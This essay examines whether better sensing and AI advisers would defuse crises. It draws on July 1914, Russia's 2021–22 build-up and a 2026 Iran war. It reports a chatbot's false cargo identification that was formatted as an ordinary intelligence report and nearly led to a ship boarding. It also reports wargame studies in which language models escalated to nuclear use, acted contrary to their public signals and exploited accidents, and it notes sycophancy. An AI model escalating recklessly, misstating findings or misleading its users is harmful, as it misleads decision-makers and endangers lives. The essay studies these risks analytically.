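During the July 1914 crisis, Germany sent "tension travellers" into Russia to see what they could. *War Premeditated?* (1976), a study of German intelligence in that period, mentions one who returned from his second trip to Warsaw around 30 July. He had seen many troop trains heading from Kiev towards the Austrian border. An agent in Ukraine cabled that a division had left Poltava for Kiev.

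Such reports were often right about what one person had seen but wrong about what it meant. On 26 July the German attaché in St Petersburg reported that Russia had ordered mobilisation in the Kiev and Odessa districts, when it had only begun preparatory measures. The French attaché made the same mistake, so German prejudice does not explain it. When Russia did order general mobilisation, Berlin was sceptical at first. The generals on the Prussian frontier were less surprised. One of them had ridden along the border and, on the morning of 30 July, hours before the Tsar agreed to general mobilisation, sent his wife a coded telegram warning that the "music" was about to start.

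Diplomatic secrets leaked too. On 11 July the German ambassador in Rome hinted at Austria's plans to the Italian foreign minister, who telegraphed the news to his ambassadors. Russia apparently intercepted the message, according to *Missed Signals* (Sass 2014). The British ambassador in Vienna learned of the plans from a retired Austrian diplomat and told London on 16 July. The public and most politicians were paying attention to other matters, but the foreign ministries had about a week's notice of the ultimatum and, according to *The First World War*, eventually knew that the others knew as well.

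The leak did not calm anyone. In *Confrontation with Serbia*, Williamson (1993) thinks Russia almost certainly passed the news to Belgrade. On 18 July the Serbian prime minister told his envoys that Serbia would accept no infringement of its sovereignty, and his position hardened from then on. After Vienna discovered the leak, it told Berlin less, and the Germans saw the ultimatum too late to change it. Part of this is inference, because many telegrams between Belgrade and St Petersburg from those weeks are missing.

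A modern government would have much better evidence about Kiev and Odessa. Satellites could photograph the railway yards the same day, even through cloud if they carried radar, and software could compare the number of wagons with last week's. Residents would post videos of the trains, and listening stations would pick up the units' radios.

### Forces and resolve

Whether better intelligence makes war less likely depends on what the two sides are wrong about. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. For example, two states might be dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

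But if both are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Better intelligence about forces could help settle this disagreement about relative strength.

War can also start when two states agree about their relative strength. In Fearon's model, one state may not know how much its rival is willing to suffer over the issue, which strategists call its resolve. Suppose the states are dividing $100, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. If war would cost the rival $20, it will accept anything that leaves it at least $30, so the first state can take $70. If war would cost the rival only $5, it will fight if left with less than $45, so the first state can safely take only $55.

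Suppose the first state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival is the reluctant kind. Demanding $70 brings it 0.8 × $70 + 0.2 × $30, or $62 on average, which is more than the safe $55, so it rationally accepts a one-in-five chance of war. Perfect photographs of the rival's army would not change this calculation.

A rival's announcement that it will fight is not convincing, because a reluctant rival would say the same thing to get a better deal. Fearon calls this an incentive to misrepresent. A government can make its words more believable by taking steps that a bluffing government would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation at home, but these steps can themselves bring war closer.

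Fearon's examples from July 1914 fit this closely. On 21 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Jagow, in Berlin, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so he would have expected this warning even if Russia were bluffing. Bethmann Hollweg was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking London directly what it would do, and Grey may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

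Better sensing would have helped more in 1904, when Russia and Japan went to war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not easily correct Russia's overconfidence without giving up some of the advantage it was counting on.

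Satellites would have shown the Russians Japan's ships and barracks, but not how well its soldiers were trained. AI may widen the gap between what satellites show and what a military can do. A rival can count drones on a runway from orbit but can't see how good their software is, and the owner has good reason to hide or exaggerate its quality.

### Russia's build-up around Ukraine, 2021–22

Outsiders saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in detail but still disagreed about whether it would invade. By October 2021 the White House expected an enormous crisis, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Russia again had about 90,000 troops near the border and was sending more. Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to make clear that the United States knew about the troop movements. American officials also gave details to Ukraine's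 president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to European governments and eventually to the public.

Commercial satellite companies such as Maxar published pictures of the growing camps, so journalists could check part of the story themselves. By February there were about 150,000 troops. Analysts paid particular attention to blood supplies moving towards the border, which made an exercise a less likely explanation.

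Britain and the Baltic states took the danger of a Russian invasion of Ukraine seriously. French and German officials accepted that Russia could invade but doubted that it would. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Zelensky suspected a bluff and worried that talk of war was causing panic and damaging the economy.

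The doubters were being reasonable, because a bluff has to look real, and a state that wants concessions may send 150,000 troops to a border just as a state that wants to invade may. The French were also right about how much Russia would lose by invading, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw it too.

American officials struggled to predict when Russia would invade. They suggested dates in January and mid-February that passed without an invasion, before Biden correctly warned on 18 February that Russia would attack within the week. According to The Intercept (2022), American intelligence judged that Putin had waited until almost the last minute to decide. If so, for most of the winter there was no final decision to discover, just as Britain had not yet decided in late July 1914 whether to fight.

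Exposing the plan did not stop it because Putin's worst mistake was expecting Ukraine to collapse quickly, and learning that Washington had counted his battalions gave him no reason to revise that belief. Russian intelligence officers either failed to foresee how hard Ukrainians would fight or failed to tell him, and Western analysts also underestimated Ukraine.

The warnings helped Ukraine and its partners resist the attack, though they failed to prevent it. On 17 February the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council what pretexts to expect from Russia, including a fabricated bombing and a staged drone strike. This made it harder for Moscow to pass off an invasion as a response to Ukrainian aggression. The warnings also gave Ukraine's partners time to send weapons and prepare a common response. In *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (Freedman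 and Freedman, 2026), Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who then led Britain's armed forces, says that "extraordinary intelligence" helped Britain commit itself early. Ukraine still prepared for the main attack in the wrong place, the eastern Donbas region, and was heavily outnumbered north of Kyiv.

### Chinese firms and the Iran war of 2026

Four years later, MizarVision, a Chinese company with fewer than 200 employees, posted labelled satellite pictures of the American build-up in the days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* lists an image from 24 February of aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and one from 27 February of about eleven F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel. The company had been publishing analyses of two American aircraft carriers' movements since at least 2025,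 according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima.

MizarVision does not disclose its sources, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* found signs that the firm uses Chinese and Western satellite pictures and the position signals that many ships and aircraft broadcast. AI sorts through this data and identifies particular types of aircraft and missile-defence systems. Another firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had locked onto more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft within a few days in late January and early February, and had recorded over 100,000 military-related movements.

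These are advertising claims. Crews often broadcast their positions for safety, so a large count may include nothing they wanted to hide. MizarVision also says it saw the American preparations to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", but the operation surprised Beijing. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence was embarrassed and has let companies boast on its behalf. A person familiar with MizarVision's platform said it had no real-time access to American satellite imagery.

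But an attacker can target a hangar without a real-time picture. American defence intelligence concluded that Iran was using MizarVision's images to refine its targeting, according to an ABC News report cited in Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026). In May Washington sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses MizarVision of publishing open-source images, The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. Iran would not have needed public posts to get images from the last two.

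The American government also tried to limit the supply of pictures. Planet Labs, a large Californian satellite company, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days, as The American Bazaar (2026) reports. The longer delay was meant to stop adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). On 4 April the company said it would withhold them indefinitely, starting with those from 9 March. Shakil (2026) reports that it was complying with a request Washington had made to every satellite imagery provider.

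This probably did little to limit MizarVision's access to images. Planet said MizarVision was not a customer and that none of the firm's wartime images came from Planet's satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American researcher, believes MizarVision buys many of its images from a Chinese satellite network.

News organisations lost more, because they had used Planet's pictures to verify strikes and assess damage, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people. Several news organisations later reported that American military investigators had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Independent pictures matter most in such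 disputes, and here one of the parties was the government asking companies to withhold them.

### When transparency calms and when it inflames

Satellite images calm a crisis most easily when they disprove a false alarm. By the next morning, images of undamaged ground could refute a claim like Pakistan's in May 2025 that Indian missiles had landed around Amritsar.

Satellites also make it very hard for a government to call up hundreds of thousands of reservists in secret. Its rival can therefore wait a little longer, with less risk, before calling up its own. A state that wants to reassure its neighbours can leave its aircraft in the open and its trains in their depots.

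But aircraft in the open are also easy to hit. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, said of foreign help to Iran that "ultimately we move things around". Such moves are sensible during a war but alarming in a standoff, as in the Taiwan scenario. Pictures are most likely to calm a crisis early, before the two sides' forces are within range of each other and ready to fire, because after that they also help with targeting.

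Publishing satellite images can make a crisis harder to manage even if nobody uses them for targeting. In 1962 Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles in Cuba and telling the public, which gave him time to settle on a blockade. If a company had posted the photographs on the first day, with the missiles labelled, he would have faced demands for immediate action before he had decided what to do.

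It can also be unclear whether a government is behind a post. Fedasiuk notes that the Chinese state can benefit from private companies' work while disclaiming responsibility for it. If a Chinese start-up published the location of an American carrier near Taiwan, the US president might not know whether Beijing was making a threat or the company was advertising its services.

### Fabricated pictures and voices

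AI has also made convincing false evidence easy to make. When deepfaked apologies and admissions of defeat circulated in May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani governments could check them by asking their own officials, but the public could not. People who believe the enemy has just surrendered may be angry when their leaders accept a ceasefire.

An audio recording from the Iran war was harder to judge. In early March Jing'an released what it said was a conversation between the crews of two American B-2 stealth bombers during the first strikes, and boasted that to AI "there is no absolute 'stealth'". It later deleted the recording. American officials and former analysts doubt that a Chinese company could intercept such communications, but nobody has publicly shown the recording to be fake. A Pentagon denial would not have settled the matter, because the Pentagon would have reason to deny a genuine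 interception too.

A faked photograph of an airbase is easier to expose than a faked recording of a president privately ordering an attack. Another satellite can photograph the same base the next day, though this works less well if companies are withholding their pictures. A private conversation has no second recording to check against. Fabrication is therefore most dangerous when it concerns what leaders intend, which is also where satellites help least.

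### Which mistakes of 1914 would better sensing have corrected?

| False belief in 1914 | Effect of better sensing |
|---|---|
| Russia had ordered mobilisation in Kiev and Odessa by 26 July | Corrected within about a day |
| Russia was telling the truth when it denied calling up troops | Corrected, but the truth would have alarmed Berlin, because the preparations included districts facing Germany |
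| French aircraft had bombed the area around Nuremberg, as Germany said when it declared war on France | Disproved quickly, but Germany had already decided to fight |
| Russia would bluster and then back down | Not corrected until Russian troops began to move |
| Britain would probably stay out | Not corrected, because the cabinet had not decided |
| Grey had offered to keep France neutral on 1 August | Not corrected, since the mistake arose in a conversation |
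| Russia would crush Germany within a few years | Possibly strengthened by pictures of new Russian railways |

The beliefs about Russian and British resolve did the most damage, and satellites would have done the least to correct them. When Germany gave Austria the blank cheque on 5–6 July, it was guessing how Russia would react to a move against Serbia that Austria had not yet made. There were no Russian preparations to photograph until almost three weeks later.

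From 26 July, better sensing could have made a difference. Bethmann Hollweg did not press Vienna to negotiate until the partial mobilisation had persuaded him that Russia was not bluffing. Clear pictures of Russia's earlier preparations might have convinced him on the 27th, the day before Austria declared war on Serbia, when his pressure would have had a better chance of working.

But Moltke would have seen the same satellite pictures as Bethmann Hollweg. With modern intelligence, Germany would probably have known of Russia's general mobilisation on the evening of 30 July instead of the next morning, and its generals could have demanded German mobilisation half a day sooner. At best, satellites could plausibly have given Bethmann Hollweg two or three more days to restrain Austria, at the risk of giving Moltke an earlier reason to march.

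## Do AI advisers push leaders towards escalation?

Governments increasingly use *AI decision support* to work out what satellite pictures and intercepted messages mean. These systems gather information, interpret it or recommend actions, while a human formally decides. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake brought the American military close to boarding a Chinese ship.

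CNN broke the news on 18 September that the US military had been planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). The plan was based on an intelligence report that identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme, but the identification came from a chatbot and was wrong. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account in enough detail to trace the error through each stage.

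| Stage | What happened | Did a check work? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | An analyst at Special Operations Command gives a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combines open sources with classified intercepts and misidentifies the cargo. | No. The analyst does not notice. |
| Writing | The analyst uses AI again, to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports. | No. The result looks like any other report. |
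| Circulation | Commanders receive the report and treat it as accurate. | No. They start preparing to board. |
| Preparation | A boarding team gets ready and aircraft take off. | Yes. Officials look at the report again, discover the chatbot's role and call off the operation. |

The formatting may have done as much damage as the original error. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo could have asked to see the manifest. Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, has a very similar worry, that decision-makers will take software's guesses as ordinary facts.

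The last check worked, and it is a real safeguard, though a late one, if boarding a foreign ship always triggers a second look at the intelligence. But the check may have happened only because one officer was curious, in which case the next error may get through.

The account comes entirely from four unnamed people. According to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the boarding team, and one of those two, along with a third person, described the aircraft. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

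The claim that the report "almost started a war" also comes from one of these sources, and may be too strong. In 1993, with no AI involved, the United States insisted that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. Beijing was furious, but nobody fought. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

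CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the armed forces have no shared guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators have since demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations.

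### Twenty-one simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship incident gave false information. An AI adviser could also have accurate information and still recommend something reckless. Researchers have mostly studied this second risk by having language models play crisis games.

In the most detailed of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) acted as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

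On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. Next, it gave a public *signal* of what it intended to do and privately chose an *action*, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers showing which were more extreme.

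Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the more extreme action. Similarly, after the collision in the Taiwan scenario, Washington can't tell whether Beijing lost contact with the boat, as it claims. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more reckless than they were.

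In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for using tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which never went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, accidents pushed GPT-5.2 up to all-out war, once from a final nuclear warning and once from a campaign of nuclear strikes.

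No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes.

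### What changed under a deadline

Some of the scenarios had a fixed final turn, after which the side that was behind would lose for good. The others were open-ended, with a distant limit of 40 turns. In games between different models, the results almost reversed from one kind of scenario to the other.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Reached the rung for nuclear use (all games) |
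|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 79% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint, acted with restraint and lost. When there was a deadline, it escalated to nuclear use in every game. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once a game turned nuclear it usually escalated further than it had signalled.

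In one game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional mobilisation on the nineteenth. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled", and an accident turned it into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won.

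In July 1914, German officials similarly expected Russia to bluster and back down. Past restraint is poor evidence of how leaders will act once they believe that waiting means defeat.

Each model played only twelve games. If a model's wins had fallen at random across those games, a split as complete as GPT-5.2's would occur about once in 33 tries, and the same is true of Claude's. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a possible one. Payne also acknowledges that the deadline games had different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so something other than the deadline could explain the difference.

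### What a game with winners can show

Payne's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. Fearon describes settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, but this game has none because one side's gain is always the other's loss. A model that never concedes may therefore simply be playing well under these rules.

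The game also leaves out most of what makes nuclear weapons frightening. It ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win, whereas in a real war the other side's submarines could still retaliate.

The instructions pushed in the same direction. One leader's profile called him unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and in some scenarios the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne found preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power, but this finding is less impressive because the scenario supplied the argument.

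The game is more useful for comparing models. All three played by the same rules in similar roles, yet one pairing could reach nuclear use within a few turns while another never did. The results also suggest that a model that looks safe in a relaxed test may behave differently in an urgent one. A defence ministry choosing an AI adviser would want to know this, but it can't infer from the results how often the adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

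### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tests models without making them compete. It uses 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Different versions of each scenario change which country the model is advising, and some add sentences that raise the stakes. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

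In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. The share that recommended using nuclear weapons was below 2 per cent for every model, and zero for Claude.

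Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the rung for nuclear use in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The benchmark asks for a single decision and has no penalty for restraint, whereas a model that shows restraint in Payne's game loses territory. Neither result shows how aggressive the model is in general. The way an official sets up a question may affect the advice as much as the choice of model does.

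The benchmark's most worrying finding for a crisis is that models answer inconsistently. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent. An official who asks once has no sign that the next answer might be different. Officials who already want to issue a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one.

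The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and models advising China sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if American analysts used the same models to predict what North Korea would do, they might mistake its government's reputation for evidence of its plans.

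Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects. The additions significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The benchmark has no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it can't show whether AI advisers are more aggressive than the people they would assist. Its answer options also omit much ordinary diplomacy, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across the whole sample, they tended to propose combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

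### Earlier studies and a cheap remedy

Much of the public worry about warlike chatbots goes back to two studies from 2024, whose models are now several generations old. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most had not had the usual training, in which people reward the answers they prefer. In the second, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

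In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter then tested whether a user without technical training could reduce escalation. They reused Rivera's 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each country could choose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran the game ten times under each condition.

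| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less random output (temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness (temperature 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to reason about de-escalation lowered its escalation score much more than giving it a short summary of research on escalation, which cut the score by only about 8 per cent. With the instruction, the model stopped taking nuclear actions.

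Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation is not built into every language model, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. GPT-5.2 lost all four of Payne's open-ended games because it held back. A government might drop the de-escalation instruction once it thought a rival was exploiting it.

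Newer models have replaced those tested in all of these studies, even the 2026 ones, so the percentages are already out of date. The dependence on wording and setting has appeared in study after study, so officials should expect it in a new model until tests show otherwise.

### Do people defer to the machine?

An AI adviser that recommends escalation has no effect if nobody listens to it, so the danger depends partly on how strongly people tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias).

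Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national-security setting, and some received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Participants also responded to how competent the adviser was said to be.

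This matters for American policy because the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that it would give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Few of them will become experts, and many will learn just enough to use a chatbot every day, which may be the most dangerous level of knowledge.

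In a Dutch experiment with 124 police officers, however, published in 2023 by Friso Selten and colleagues, officers were more willing to trust and follow an AI recommendation when it matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made little difference. On this evidence, AI may strengthen people's existing views more than it changes their minds. An American officer in the middle of a war with Iran might find it quite believable that a ship in the region was carrying parts for a nuclear weapon.

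In March 2003 the automated system of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both British airmen. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received the false missile warning of 1983, had a few minutes to think and an independent idea of what an attack should look like. He doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles.

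None of the experiments tested presidents or generals under real pressure. Leaders may be more careful than volunteers because more depends on their decisions, or less careful because they are exhausted and have no time to check the advice. In most of the wargames only models play, and the rest compare models with people, so none of them shows how people use a model's advice. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, for example, gave the same simulated Taiwan Strait crisis to a committee of humans and to GPT-4. It would be more useful to compare two human committees, one with an AI adviser and one without.

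### The case for AI advisers

An AI adviser does not have to be very good to improve on a tired official with a war plan to protect. Elbaum and Panter point out that language models can read more material than people can and run many more simulated crises. Supporters of AI advisers hope mainly for more options, better checking and a willingness to disagree.

Leaders in 1914 needed more options. When the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east on 1 August, Moltke told him it could not be done. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the German railway section, later published a book explaining how most of the army could have gone east within two weeks. Planning software might have given the Kaiser a rough version of that plan the same evening. It would not have mattered on 1 August, because the British offer of neutrality that prompted his request turned out not to exist. But a workable eastern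 plan in the last week of July would have let Germany respond to Russia without attacking France. Planning software could similarly help a modern president find a way to break a blockade without bombing the mainland.

AI could also check things that people miss. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Investigators found that the US military had overlooked an intelligence analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software that searched every database before a strike might have found the note.

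But the ship incident began with this kind of search, when a chatbot combined several sources and drew a false conclusion. AI checking is safest when it leads a person back to an original document, such as the note about the school or the ship's manifest, and much less safe when the AI's summary replaces the document. It would also have taken little effort to have a second model look only for reasons the cargo might be harmless, though that model might have repeated the mistake if it used the same data.

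People in 1914 also needed this kind of check. Lichnowsky's mistaken report of a British offer held up part of the German army for some hours, and Germany's declaration of war on France cited bombing that never happened. Human advisers also make things up or pass on what others have made up, so it is fair to compare AI advisers' error rate with theirs. Nobody has published such a comparison for real intelligence reports.

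### The advisers of 1914

The strongest argument for AI advisers may be that they have no careers to protect. Joffre threatened to resign to get his mobilisation order. Conrad had repeatedly urged war against Serbia for years before the assassination gave him his chance. On 30 July the chief of the Russian general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, said that once he had the order for general mobilisation, he would smash his telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it. An AI adviser has no reputation staked on a plan and no reason to stop leaders from cancelling one.

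Advisers in 1914 also risked their standing by being honest. Lichnowsky's warnings, for example, lost him the chancellor's trust. A president can get advice that contradicts the whole cabinet from an AI system, which has no career to lose.

Several research teams have found that language models tend to agree with the person asking, which is called sycophancy. Training also gives a model leanings that can be harder to see than a general's ambition. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human preferences, though only its developer could confirm that. If every ministry consults the same model, what looks like agreement between independent experts may be one opinion repeated.

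Human advisers have something to lose in a nuclear war, and Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lacked fear. Fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, though it had not restrained Moltke in 1914.

AI would not remove the generals' influence either, because someone has to choose its data and write its instructions. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, a request to think about de-escalation, added to instructions of about 1,800 words, cut escalation by more than half. A general staff that wanted war could presumably push the advice towards escalation. If Moltke's staff had set up the Kaiser's AI adviser with only the western war plan in its files, its advice would probably have been much the same as Moltke's, that the plan could not be changed. The Kaiser might have been less inclined to argue with the AI than with Moltke, whom he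 knew to be responsible for the plan.

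## Does machine speed leave time for diplomacy?

Leaders can weigh advice only if they have time to hear it. In the nineteenth century, the telegraph seemed to take that time away.

In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. No working cable crossed the Atlantic, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London, and Britain's demand for their release took more than two weeks to reach Washington. Tempers had cooled a little by then, and the American government gave the envoys up. In *Under the Wire*, a history of how the telegraph changed diplomacy, Nickles opens the discussion of speed with this affair and argues that faster disputes led statesmen into more emotional decisions, and that public opinion was often belligerent when a crisis unfolded quickly.

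By 1914 a message could cross Europe almost instantly, but a secret one still needed clerks at both ends. One clerk replaced the words with code groups from a codebook and then enciphered them, and another reversed the process. *Under the Wire* (Steury 2004), a review of Nickles's book in a CIA journal, describes diplomats in the telegraph's early decades as unused to sustained work and unready for the new pace.

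Germany later published its July Crisis telegrams with their times of dispatch and arrival. Lichnowsky's report of Grey's warning left London at 6.39 p.m. on 29 July and reached Berlin at 9.12 p.m., about an hour and a half later allowing for the time difference. Clerks then had to decipher it, and by the usual account Bethmann Hollweg read it only after making his neutrality offer to the British ambassador that night. Lichnowsky's mistaken report of a British offer on 1 August took about four hours to arrive.

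Kaiser Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas avoided the cipher clerks by writing to each other in uncoded English, but their first telegrams still crossed in the early hours of 29 July. Nicholas asked Wilhelm to restrain Austria, and Wilhelm, before reading the request, had written that he was already trying to. CircleID (2014) blames such crossings for "mayhem", which is too strong a word for this pair.

In his chapter on the July Crisis in *The Culture of Time and Space, 1880-1918*, Kern (1983) argues that diplomacy failed partly because diplomats could not cope with the volume and speed of electronic messages. Exhausted men were reading new telegrams before they had settled their answers to the last ones.

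But some of the worst delays had nothing to do with the telegraph. Serbia answered the ultimatum on the evening of 25 July, but according to Martel, the Kaiser did not read the answer until the morning of the 28th, only hours before Austria declared war. The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, was away campaigning when the ultimatum arrived with its forty-eight-hour deadline, so the finance minister had to receive it, according to Mental Floss.

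Austria's declaration of war was quick because Berchtold did not encode it. Advance's *The Telegram That Opened the Century's Slaughterhouse* recounts that he sent it as a plain telegram in French, which reached Pašić in Niš. Pašić at first suspected a hoax.

### Time to correct a mistake

A fast message is dangerous mainly when people act on it before anyone can correct it. On 1 August Berlin believed in the British offer for almost seven hours, but the German army needed about two weeks to deploy, so the delay did little damage. A similar delay looks much more dangerous with later weapons, which can be used sooner.

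| Event | How long it takes | Chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret telegram from London to Berlin, 1914 | About 1½ to 4 hours in the two cases above, plus deciphering | The sender can correct it, but the correction takes as long again |
| German deployment by rail, 1914 | About two weeks | The government can halt it, at a military cost |
| Land-based missile between the United States and China | About half an hour | None after launch |
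| Cyber operation | Weeks to years of preparation, then seconds to hours | Good before release, poor afterwards |
| Automated defence of a warship | Seconds to a minute or two | A crew member may override it, if the crew member is quick |

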